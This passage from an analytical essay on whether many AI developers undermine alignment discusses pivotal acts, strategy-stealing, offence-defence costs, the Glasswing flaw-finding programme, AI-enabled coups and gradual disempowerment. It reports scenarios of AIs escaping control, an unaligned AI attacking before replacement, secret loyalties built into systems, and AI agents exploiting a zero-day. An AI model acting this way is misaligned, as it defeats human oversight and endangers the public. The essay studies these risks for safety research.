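History offers some evidence of how much a technological advantage can achieve. The participants in the 2014 discussion argued over the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated millions. Some pointed out that disease and large numbers of local rebels helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find local allies too. They also discussed the years after 1945, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. One participant thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities immediately. Another replied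 that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have overrun the rest of Europe. The United States did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. Sam Roggeveen of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wrote in 2026 that it is unclear how much being second, third or fourth with nuclear weapons mattered in the Cold War.

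Mateusz adds that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted. These wars are an imperfect comparison, because destroying a data centre is easier than governing Afghanistan. But a permanent ban on dangerous AI is much more like governing, because it needs monitoring and enforcement inside every country.

An early lead might last longer economically. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a paper from the American research institute RAND, considers whether such a lead could grow instead of shrinking, and points out that rivals may match a leader's models without matching its economic gains. But a poorer country with an equally capable model could still do grave harm with it, so wealth alone would not enable the leader to prevent that harm.

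### What if nobody gives the order?

Seth Herd, who wrote *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, originally thought that the first people with an obedient AGI would probably not use it to stop the others. If AI improves fairly gradually, their system would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking into them and then watch the whole world for new ones, because it wouldn't be able to build microscopic robots that melt every chip. This might fail or lead to a nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try it. A government would be more likely to try, but the risk of war would also be greater.

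Obedient AGIs would then spread until some owner ordered a first strike. The attacker's AGI could prepare in secret by building factories that copy themselves, underground or in space if necessary. Herd fears that the worst owner would strike first, because decent people are reluctant to give such orders.

Readers found an apparent contradiction here. If the first side to attack wins, then the first attack is a pivotal act and can't have been very difficult. And if a pivotal act is too difficult, even a successful attacker can't prevent new rivals from appearing. Herd answered that an act can be feasible but bloody, so a ruthless owner goes ahead while decent owners put it off. This removes the contradiction, but the result then depends on the owners' characters, which alignment in the narrow sense doesn't improve.

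Another reader doubted that an attacker who hides and grows has any special advantage, since the defenders' AIs could grow just as fast and would start with more resources. Herd replied that the ruthless side would start growing earlier, and that it is easier to set off an explosion than to build something that withstands one. Someone else pointed out that every owner would have superhuman advice, so their AIs would tell them if fighting would plainly leave most of them worse off than a bargain would. Herd agreed, but was not sure that a good enough bargain exists.

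The discussion changed Herd's forecast. He now thought the danger of letting such systems spread would be so obvious that the first group to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. He hoped the group would declare a worldwide moratorium, enforce it with as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely so that other governments would accept it. He also thought the world could survive a handful of superintelligent AIs controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely.

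One commenter was less sure that anyone would act. A company would have to break into other countries' computers and destroy property, which is illegal, and no leading laboratory had shown any sign of planning this. The American government might do it, but would hesitate to provoke a war when it didn't know how far its rivals had got. The commenter thought it unreasonable to be more than about 80% confident that the United States would block every adversary in time.

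### The case against planning a pivotal act

A plan of this kind can do harm long before anyone carries it out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Andrew Critch (2022) considers a company that means to shut down all other AGI projects by hacking, physical sabotage, media campaigns or threats. The company would need staff who could tolerate being hostile to the rest of the world. Outsiders would not want to work with them, and as the company grew, the staff would start to distrust one another. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves.

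Rivals would also learn of the plan, if only because employees change jobs. They would have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, so they would race harder and take more risks. Between states, the fear could be worse. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that a country that believes it is losing, even mistakenly, may see this as a threat to its existence and respond with extreme measures, possibly nuclear ones.

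Critch thinks that humanity should develop the ability to destroy dangerous hardware, such as non-nuclear devices that disable electronics, in case an AGI escapes or an irresponsible country builds one unsafely. But he objects to AI companies giving themselves the job. Nobody has authorised them to attack other people's property, and an AGI that prescribes such an attack may be deceiving its owner. Critch accepts that if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an AGI that causes human extinction, but this doesn't mean that the first company must stop them by itself. Before it has AGI, the company will probably develop other surprising abilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and they can help bring in regulation. Critch's later post, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposes that many people and institutions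 bring about the necessary change through many separate acts. This takes more coordination but requires less extreme risks.

One reader answered that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The reader explained that people who favour a pivotal act usually know its drawbacks but are much more pessimistic about persuading the United Nations or anyone else to act. Another reader suggested that the less technical ability a group has, the more political ability it needs, and vice versa. Critch liked this framing. Yudkowsky was not persuaded by the proposal for a gentler process. According to one reader's attempted paraphrase, he replied that Critch's example, an "AI immune system", would also require steps outside what is politically acceptable.

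The disagreement is largely about what happens if nobody performs a pivotal act. Let m be the chance that the AI is misaligned in a way that makes the order itself a catastrophe, w the chance that the attempt starts a catastrophic war even if the AI is aligned, and u the chance of catastrophe if the owner does nothing. If a successful act removes the danger for good, giving the order reduces the risk only when:

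m + (1 − m) × w < u

If m is 10% and w is 20%, the left side is 28%, so the owner should act only if u, the chance of catastrophe otherwise, is above 28%. Yudkowsky thinks u is close to 1, and would accept a pivotal act with an almost 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Critch expects that outsiders can be persuaded to help, which lowers u and makes a pivotal act much less attractive. As with ordinary deployment, the owner who most underestimated the danger from its own AI would be the most willing to act.

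Governments could do the same work with less of this danger. They already have inspectors, courts and armies, and they can make rules that bind everyone within their borders. If the main rivals take part, none of them has to fear a surprise attack by the others. A government acting alone loses most of this benefit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that every month of lead will also matter for safety. A rival that believes his claim about military advantage has a strong reason to strike before the lead becomes decisive.

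An aligned AI might help governments detect secret projects, but the governments would still have to reach an agreement themselves. Governments could also begin restricting dangerous AI before anyone has solved alignment. So a developer who expects governments to stop the other projects is relying on politics, and needs a reason to think its own capabilities work makes agreement between governments easier.

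A developer that expects its own AI to stop the unaligned ones also can hardly admit to the plan. Critch reported in 2022 that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold this view, though a reader of dynomight's essay suspected that it was every major laboratory's unstated plan. A company with such a plan is asking the public to accept present dangers for the sake of a future seizure of power that nobody has been able to debate. If it has no such plan, it can't use the pivotal act to answer the many-developers objection.

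## Could many aligned AIs hold off a few unaligned ones?

If careful developers and governments own most of the world's AI systems, chips and money, their aligned AIs might keep unaligned ones in check, and nobody would have to stop unaligned AIs from existing. This reply accepts steps 2 and 3 of the many-developers objection but denies step 4, the claim that an unaligned system can do grave harm that aligned systems don't prevent. Unlike a pivotal act, this defense doesn't require anyone to attack first.

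### Copying the other side's strategy

This reply is based on an idea from Christiano (2019), *The strategy-stealing assumption*. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a comparable one that would "capture a similar amount of flexible influence". Flexible influence means things that are useful whatever one wants, such as money, computing power and allies. "Stealing" here means copying. Mathematicians use the term for a kind of proof about games, showing that the second player can't have a sure way to win if the first player could use it instead.

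Suppose that unaligned AIs control 1% of the world's resources and that people with aligned AIs control the other 99%. We can divide the 99% into 99 groups, each with as much as the unaligned AIs have. If every group can copy whatever the unaligned AIs do, and so use its resources equally well, there is no reason to expect the unaligned AIs to do better than any one group. Each of the 100 players should then end up with about 1% of the influence on average, so the 99 groups together keep about 99%.

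Christiano meant this as a premise for arguments about alignment schemes, and was interested in how it might fail. In the comments on the post, Wei Dai preferred to treat it as a goal. That makes sense only if researchers can achieve it without too much difficulty and if influence would get people most of what they want. Otherwise, Wei Dai suggested, seeking a decisive lead or coordinating the world's governments would be better.

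This defense could fail if people care less about the distant future than unaligned AIs do. Suppose people start with 99 units of resources and unaligned AIs with 1. If people devote a tenth of theirs to the distant future and spend the rest on living well now, while unaligned AIs devote everything to it, the contest is between 9.9 units and 1. People then end up with about 91% of the influence instead of 99%. Christiano regarded this as a one-time loss that leaves the rest of the argument intact. Wei Dai answered that a one-time loss could still cost much of the future's potential value. Both can be right, depending on people's starting share. If they begin with 60% of resources instead of 99%, dividing their spending the same way leaves them with only about 13% of the influence.

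Christiano was also concerned that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, which is much worse than dropping out of the competition. If the owners of a third of the aligned side's resources drop out, 66 units remain against 1, and the aligned side still gets more than 98% of the influence. If they put unaligned AIs in charge of those resources instead, the split is 66 to 34. A company makes this kind of transfer when it hurriedly lets a badly aligned AI run its business. So step 3 still matters to the reply, because the aligned side will have 99% of the resources only if nearly everyone adopts alignment methods that work.

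### Can a correctable AI keep up?

Many alignment researchers hope to build AI that is *corrigible*, meaning it lets its owner correct it or shut it down. In the thread under Soares's note, one participant doubted that such an AI could copy everything an unaligned AI does. The participant's reason was that developers will probably find it easier to build a limited AI than one they can trust to act alone, and a limited AI is less powerful by design. The participant who had brought up strategy-stealing replied that a corrigible AI need not be limited, as long as it is safe for its owner and able to compete.

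Wei Dai had already challenged Christiano on this, arguing that people make mistakes about what will serve their goals. An AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't, especially when there are unaligned AIs to exploit them. One such mistake is failing to understand a complicated strategy, and people will struggle to copy what they don't understand.

Christiano replied that owners can give broad instructions. An owner can tell the AI to make money and keep the owner in control of the business and its profits, without having to think of starting a car company. Wei Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower help, such as scheduling an appointment or fixing a bug. Wei Dai suspected Christiano of relying on narrow wishes when arguing that the AI would be safe and on broad ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano answered that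 the narrow methods were only a stage of training. The AI that people finally use would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgement of which resources are useful would take into account everything unaligned AIs know. It would serve what its owner would want after reflection, which may differ from what the owner asks for now.

This makes the AI more competitive by giving it a lot of discretion. Another participant, riceissa, pointed out that people often change their minds when they reflect, so an owner may well be unhappy with an AI that acts on what they would want after reflection. Christiano expected that an AI that was well calibrated and understood people would be right on average about when to accept correction. But an owner can't easily tell such an AI from one that just ignores correction. Unsure owners will overrule it more often, and each time they give up some of the strategies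 it could have copied.

A large enough aligned side, though, can keep most of the influence even if its AIs are less effective. Suppose it has 99 times the resources of the unaligned side, but human supervision makes its AIs only half as effective. Its advantage is then 49.5 to 1, which still gives it 98% of the influence. This assumes that influence grows in proportion to resources and effectiveness, which is plausible when AIs compete for customers over several years. It is much less plausible in a sudden attack, when waiting an hour for a person's approval could matter more than having 99 times as many chips. Such delays could also put a guardian AI at a disadvantage.

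### When a small share is enough

The strategy-stealing argument concerns shares of influence, but a few unaligned AIs might do grave harm without ever gaining much influence. Similarly, someone who owns 1% of a city can't outvote the other owners but can still burn the city down. If an unaligned AI released a plague, the aligned AIs would gain nothing by copying that strategy.

What matters here is the *offence-defence balance*, how much it costs to do harm compared with what it costs to prevent it. Let s be the share of resources that the attackers hold, and suppose that preventing an attack costs k times as much as making it. The defenders hold the remaining 1 − s. They can afford to prevent everything only if 1 − s is at least k × s, which means:

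s ≤ 1/(1 + k)

| Cost of prevention compared with attack | Largest share of resources that attackers can hold before defenders run out |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

For example, suppose attackers' AIs can find and exploit a software flaw for $1,000, while repairing the flaw on every affected computer costs $1 million. The attackers have $1 billion and the defenders have $99 billion. The attackers can pay for a million attacks, each using a different flaw. Preventing them all would cost $1 trillion, so the defenders can afford to prevent only about a tenth of them, despite holding 99% of the money.

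But software may not contain a million such flaws. If there are only 50,000, the defenders can repair every one for $50 billion and have money left over, and the attackers' remaining budget buys them nothing. So the result depends on whether defenders can repair every flaw, as well as on what each repair costs. It also depends on how much harm a successful attack does, since a society can absorb thousands of thefts but perhaps not one engineered pandemic.

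Defenders can sometimes rely on threats instead of protection. A state that wants to survive has a reason not to start a nuclear war, and an unaligned AI that needs power stations and chip factories may have a reason not to destroy them. Threats don't work on attackers who welcome destruction. Nielsen discusses Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. By the mid-1990s it had more than 10,000 recruits, including some trained scientists. According to the historian Charles Townshend, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands. Its leaders wanted to do far more harm than they were able to, and Nielsen fears that very capable AI would help such groups succeed.

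An unaligned AI might also attack when its chances are poor. If its developer is about to replace it with a newer model, an attempt that will probably fail may still serve its goals better than waiting. This could help the defenders, who could learn from weak early attacks before stronger ones came.

### Safe matches and fire codes

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019) is that technology may eventually make catastrophe almost unavoidable. As Nielsen explains, Bostrom's version requires only some technology that inevitably ends humanity, even an expensive and difficult one. Nielsen is concerned with a more extreme possibility, a "recipe for ruin" that would be cheap, easy to make and capable of killing nearly everyone. Nobody knows of one yet. Nielsen thinks superintelligent AI would very likely find some, but admits that this is partly intuition and that well-informed people with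 other backgrounds find it extremely unlikely.

In 2026 Nielsen added that it is better to ask how vulnerable the world is than whether the hypothesis is true. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but couldn't threaten humanity's existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, but only by using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks bioengineering has now made world-changing destruction plausible for smaller groups at much lower cost. On this account, the share of the world's resources an attacker needs has been falling.

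On this view, the danger lies in the power that AI gives, whether a person or an AI that has escaped control uses it. Nielsen compares aligning a powerful AI to making a "safe" match. Someone may succeed with one kind of match, but other people will still have ordinary ones. Societies control fire by making the surroundings safer, with requirements for less flammable materials, alarms, building inspections and fire brigades. Nielsen likewise argues that safety is a property of an AI in a particular environment, so nobody can make a superintelligent AI safe by working on the AI alone.

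Alignment in the narrow sense works roughly like a safety match, which lights only when somebody strikes it on a prepared surface. This prevents accidents but doesn't stop an arsonist.

Fire also shows how uneven the costs of attack and defense can be, since anyone can start a fire for nothing. According to National Fire Protection Association figures that Nielsen cites, Americans spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. Together that was about 1.9% of US economic output. Nielsen warns of what might happen if attackers found something a few orders of magnitude more destructive than fire.

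The same figures are also encouraging, because although fire prevention costs vastly more than a match, a rich country can afford it and most people hardly notice it. The defenders succeed partly because few people want to start fires, and because most fires go out or reach a gap they can't cross. They have also had thousands of years to learn from fires that destroyed a house or a city but left other cities standing. A society couldn't develop its building code this way if the first serious fire burned down everything.

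Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, objected that if one AI is going to dominate the world, alignment really is the goal, because everything depends on what that AI does. Nielsen accepts that alignment would matter in that case, but expects the market to keep supplying it. Nielsen also thinks alignment work has probably made a single dominant AI less likely, while speeding up progress towards one. Byrnes's point limits the match comparison to a world in which many people have matches, which is also the world that the many-developers objection describes.

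### What the defenders have in their favour

Nielsen thinks the best sceptical reply is that people will adapt, as they have before, and will have AI to help them. For every innovation like asbestos or leaded petrol, there have been thousands whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer and to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. People also developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers, and avoided the widespread ruin that might have seemed certain to somebody in 5000 BCE who heard that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power.

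Nuclear weapons are the most useful precedent, because they show that defenders can succeed without keeping knowledge secret or making everybody well-intentioned. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapon designer, thought there was a very simple way to make a bomb, and at least two people later worked out plausible designs of their own. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built such a bomb, probably because the necessary material is hard to get and a few states control it fairly well. If a dangerous technology depends on something scarce, defenders can guard that one thing instead of every possible target. This would also work against an unaligned AI, provided it couldn't make or steal the material itself.

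A reader of Nielsen's essay suggested another approach, which is to align AI to a principle such as not developing technologies that human institutions can't keep up with. The reader argued that people have often foreseen dangers early, so a superintelligent AI should be able to do so too. Several scientists who had been studying mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, publicly abandoned the work after concluding that such organisms could cause mass extinctions.

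Foresight is unreliable, however. In 1946 physicists correctly calculated that a thermonuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954 an American thermonuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers had misjudged how one of the ingredients would behave. Even an AI with perfect foresight could keep only its own developer from building a dangerous technology, and another developer's AI might have no principle against helping to build it.

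Another reader thought that outside biotechnology and nanotechnology, no plausible technology could become a recipe for ruin unless physicists are deeply wrong about how the universe works. If this is right, defenders have a much easier task because they can concentrate their money on two fields. But an AI might not need a new technology. The reader who proposed the principle about institutions also imagined AIs gradually taking over ordinary robots and infrastructure, then colluding to deprive people of basic needs. In that case, the defenders would have lost their majority of the resources before the attack began.

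Nielsen's main answer to this optimism is that AI may discover threats as fast as technology changes, while many defences need whole societies to act together, which happens only as fast as institutions change. Experts can also fail to foresee threats, as when Admiral William Leahy, a senior adviser to President Truman, told him that the atomic bomb would never go off. AI does help defenders, but it helps them most where they can act on its advice without waiting for anyone else.

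### A test in cybersecurity

The best evidence so far comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic began sharing Claude Mythos Preview, a very strong model, with selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing, months before comparable models became public. This shows how quickly defenders can use a head start, but it is weak evidence on whether aligned AIs can copy an unaligned AI's strategies, because the attackers are people with AI tools.

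According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, about 50 partners found their first 10,000 serious flaws in a month, and several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and judged that there were fewer false alarms than human testers produce.

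Organisations that owned the software could also repair it quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Companies using a separate Anthropic tool, based on a model that was already public, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Open-source software was much slower to improve. Its code is public, much of the internet relies on it, and its maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and by May had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. That was early in the usual 90-day repair period, but some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

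The backlog remained even after more time had passed. In September, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked the ledger in which Anthropic lists these flaws (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that he updated the count in November.

| Flaws in open-source software | September 2026 | November 2026 |
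|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in Anthropic's ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Withdrawn, or duplicates of others | 247 | 2,073 |
| Reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In about two months, the number of flaws waiting for repair more than doubled, while the ledger listed only 15 more fixes. At that pace, maintainers would need more than fifty years to clear the November backlog.

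The real pace of repair is probably faster. In September Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, over twice as many as the ledger, and Anthropic says it misses some repairs because maintainers don't always announce them. Many of the reported flaws are also less serious than they first appeared. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor ones.

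These corrections make the danger look smaller, but they also show why repair is slow: somebody has to read every report, including the mistaken ones, and decide what to do. In October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws and manually reviewed only about 6,000. It has since given maintainers a tool for scanning and sorting their own code. This may help, though Garrity, whom Poireault quotes, complained in November that the work of sorting reports was shifting onto the volunteers the project had promised to assist. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on the blog Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier also disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details outsiders would need to check its claims.

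The head start had ended by September, when anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's own researchers considered similarly capable. Attackers were using AI too. In The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026), Amazon's security staff describe a campaign against East Asian universities that began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours. The attacker, whom investigators suspect of links to China, gave AI agents a goal and a list of targets, and the agents chose the steps. In about 11 minutes they found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in a medical-imaging program. The attacker then sent them into a second university that ran the same software.

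So one attacker needed minutes to use a new flaw, while maintainers who received a report of a serious one took two weeks on average to patch it, if they patched it at all. But the same agents failed to force their way into machines at two universities, which suggests that ordinary precautions still stop some AI-run attacks. Garrity also found that by November, despite the backlog, attackers were exploiting almost none of the flaws that Glasswing had uncovered. Perhaps those flaws aren't very useful, or attackers have easier ways in.

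The defenders have not lost, but a head start of about five months was too short for many to use fully. Early access helped most where the organisation receiving the model also controlled the software and had staff to repair it. Volunteers with neither advantage received a longer list of problems. This fits Nielsen's argument about institutional speed better than the hope that superior resources will automatically protect everyone.

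Anthropic still hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders". That is possible if software contains a limited number of serious flaws and developers use AI to catch new ones before release. Once a developer has fixed a flaw and users have installed the update, no attacker can use that flaw against them, however capable the attacker's AI. Automated repair could also shorten the delay between finding a flaw and fixing it, although people would have to trust an AI's changes to software that hospitals and banks depend on. Anthropic also describes the period when AI finds flaws faster than people repair them as a new risk, and nobody knows how long that period will last.

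### Why biology may be harder

Responding to an outbreak takes longer than updating software. Defenders have to recognise the outbreak, develop a vaccine or treatment, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. They also need a separate dose for each person, whereas a software repair costs almost nothing to copy. The infection spreads by itself in the meantime, and the deaths it causes are permanent, unlike data loss that can be reversed from a backup.

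Biological defence is also harder to practise. Mozilla could let an AI attack Firefox thousands of times and then fix the flaws it found. Health authorities can't test a population's defences by infecting it, so they may discover the most important weaknesses only in a real outbreak. The research that would help them prepare can also help an attacker, as with the viruses used in gene therapy.

Attackers face obstacles too, because they need equipment, materials and practical skill, and no AI can do months of laboratory work in minutes. Defenders can restrict access to some of these, for instance by screening orders for genetic material, much as states have controlled the ingredients of nuclear weapons. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists but still fell far short of its aims. But capable AI could make skill less scarce, which would weaken any defence that depends on attackers' incompetence.

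Better buildings would protect people regardless of the attacker's motive or which AI helped. Nielsen mentions an observation, apparently first made by Carl Shulman, that laboratory space designed to contain dangerous germs costs only a few times as much as San Francisco property. This suggests that a rich society could protect its indoor air if biological disasters became bad enough, much as it now protects buildings against fire. But rebuilding takes decades, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the leading models.

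## If every AI obeyed its owner, would the outcome be good?

In the optimists' best case, every developer adopts an alignment method that works, nobody removes it, and no AI ever disobeys its owner. Step 3 of the many-developers objection would then be false, but owners could still use their AIs to hurt other people, or their combined actions could produce results that none of them wanted.

### Aligned with whom?

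Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI *directly aligned* if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of how this affects anyone else. An AI is *socially aligned* if it pursues society's broader goals, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one example, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network. The model succeeds, but it also makes politics much more polarised. Mark learns this and leaves the model unchanged. The model is directly aligned, because it does what Mark wants, but socially misaligned. If Mark had cared about polarisation, the same model would have been directly misaligned too.

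Economists call such effects on outsiders *externalities*. A socially aligned AI may still have harmful ones, since an AI that creates a great deal of value may be worth using even if it displaces some jobs. Externalities can also be good. A tool for scientific discovery may benefit society far more than it benefits its developer.

It is harder to say what society wants than what Mark wants. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that no general method can combine everyone's preferences into a consistent ranking of all the options, unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit therefore require a socially aligned AI to respect only the preferences people agree on. If people agree that A is better than both B and C, but not on how B compares with C, the AI has to respect the agreement about A but may choose freely between B and C. This standard still rules out human extinction,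 which nearly everyone wants to avoid.

### Owners who want to do harm

Guest and colleagues describe a *bad principal problem*, where the "principal" is whoever the AI is aligned with. If the principal wants to misuse the AI, better alignment makes matters worse. For example, a totalitarian government could use an obedient AI for mass surveillance. Alignment makes the AI more useful to the government and less likely to harm it by accident, so a government that would have been afraid to use an unreliable AI may be happy to use an aligned one.

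Some misuse comes from people other than the AI's principal. When a customer asks a chatbot for help with a biological weapon, the principal is the company that made the chatbot, and the company doesn't want to help. Better alignment with the company makes the chatbot more likely to refuse. This protects the public from the company's customers, but not from the company or a government that controls it.

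The most serious harm of this kind would be a seizure of power. Plotters today need soldiers, police and officials, any of whom might refuse to take part or warn somebody. Suppose a coup needs 100 people, each with a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that they all take part is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If obedient AI replaces 97 of them, the chance rises to 0.95³, or about 86%. These figures exaggerate the difference, because real people are more likely to obey when they see their colleagues obeying. But an AI that always obeys removes one of the main obstacles to a coup.

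In *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) expect the most likely coup plotters to be heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Such AI could enable a coup in three ways, even in established democracies: leaders could make a whole workforce of AI systems loyal only to them, a few people could keep the most powerful systems for their own use, or somebody could build a secret loyalty into a system that others rely on.

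Secret loyalties show that "every AI obeys its owner" is ambiguous. If an army buys an AI that secretly obeys its developer's chief executive, the AI is disobedient to the army but obedient to the chief executive. Assuming that AIs obey whoever legally owns them rules this case out, but it doesn't help when the legal owner is the plotter. If a president orders the state's own AI to arrest the opposition and it complies, the AI is directly aligned, but the public would be safer with one that refused.

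### Harm from competition

Owners can also cause harm just by trying to keep up with one another. Few people used to send hundreds of job applications, or hundreds of comments on a proposed law, because it took so much work. Großmann notes that AI can make this so easy that it overwhelms institutions designed for the volume people can produce on their own. If a thousand job-seekers each have an AI send 500 applications instead of 10, employers receive fifty times as many applications for the same number of jobs. The applicants as a group gain nothing, but anyone who goes back to sending 10 will probably do worse.

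The same thing can happen among companies. Suppose ten companies are each deciding whether to let their AI act without waiting for human approval. Doing so earns a company 3 units but makes the market less stable, which costs each of the ten companies 1 unit. A company therefore gains 3 − 1 = 2 by going ahead, whatever the others do, and an obedient AI will advise it to. If all ten go ahead, each ends up with:

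3 − 10 = −7

Every AI has served its owner faithfully, and every owner is worse off than if they had all held back.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, observe that most safety research had focused on one person or institution giving tasks to one AI. They expect success at this to lead soon to many people using many AIs, because rivals copy what works, outsiders will want a share of control over a powerful system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it.

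Critch and Krueger do not predict whether people will manage this well. One reason for hope is that countries agreed to ban ozone-destroying chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the problem. But in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, competing firms' trading programs helped cause a sudden collapse in American share prices, which shows that programs working for different owners can produce a result that hardly any of the owners wanted. The market soon recovered most of its losses, so the crash is weak evidence that such accidents will be catastrophic.

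In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch imagines a much worse result. Companies adopt software that manages them better than people can, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies trade mainly with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. Their goods are so cheap that nobody can prove in court that the companies do harm. By the time people realise that the companies are working against them, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

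Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and then with banks that automate instead of falling behind. The ending is the same because the pressure to produce more doesn't depend on who automates first. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down one system or company may not be enough to stop such a process.

Some readers objected that the companies in the story are simply misaligned. They argued that no shareholder wants to suffocate, so an aligned AI running a company would warn its board. Critch replied that the board might already have told the AI to stop consulting it, because consultation made the company too slow to compete. Each board would want the others to slow down, but they would fail to agree on it.

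This explains how owners could lose track of what their companies are doing, but not fully why obedient AIs would let their owners run out of air. Critch's companies also pursue goals that even their boards don't understand, which conflicts with the assumption of perfect obedience. If AIs do obey perfectly, competition could plausibly produce a hastier and less well-supervised world than anyone wants. For competition to cause extinction, something else would have to go wrong, such as a war or damage that nobody notices until it is too late.

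### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower way for people to lose control, without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in AI abilities. It points out that economies and governments serve people fairly well because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need human work and thought to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been present.

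Consumer spending is about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output goes to workers. So the economy consists largely of people making things for other people. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because many strangers want to earn a living by supplying it, and the customer has money mainly because somebody needs the customer's work.

If AI replaces most human workers, a government may come to depend on taxing AI companies. Suppose workers now provide 80% of its revenue. A strike that stops a quarter of their share costs the government 20% of its revenue. If workers provide only 8%, the same strike costs it 2%, and the government has much less reason to listen to them. The companies can also use some of their profits to persuade politicians and the public not to redistribute the rest.

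People might not notice the change because they could be getting richer. If the economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while people's share falls from 60% to 10%, their income rises from 60 units to 100. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In the more extreme case, *absolute disempowerment*, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities in an apparently rich economy. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow or avoid this, but warn that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

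Perfect obedience makes part of this less likely, because if every AI obeys a human owner, its profits still belong to a person. People who own no AI would lose influence first, and a small group of owners might keep a great deal of it. Kulveit and colleagues also consider that people may hand over decisions because AI works too fast to supervise. This could happen even with obedient AI, since an owner can order it to carry on without asking.

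People can also keep political influence without working. Pensioners do little paid work, but democratic governments take care not to offend them because they vote. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day. Governments have never had to serve a population in which hardly anyone's work was needed, so nobody knows whether votes alone would be enough to preserve people's influence.

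### Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

Großmann argues more generally that alignment doesn't "compose", meaning that a group of aligned AIs isn't necessarily an aligned group. Even if it is, its interactions with people and institutions may have bad results. So someone has to establish alignment again at each level.

The most detailed experiment Großmann cites is by Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic. They gave 12 tasks to a single copy of Claude Opus 4.1 and to a team of copies with different roles, such as manager, specialist and intern. Ten of the tasks asked for business advice and were based on real cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. One asked how a regional bank could increase its profits, and was based on a lender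 that had increased its own through discriminatory loans.

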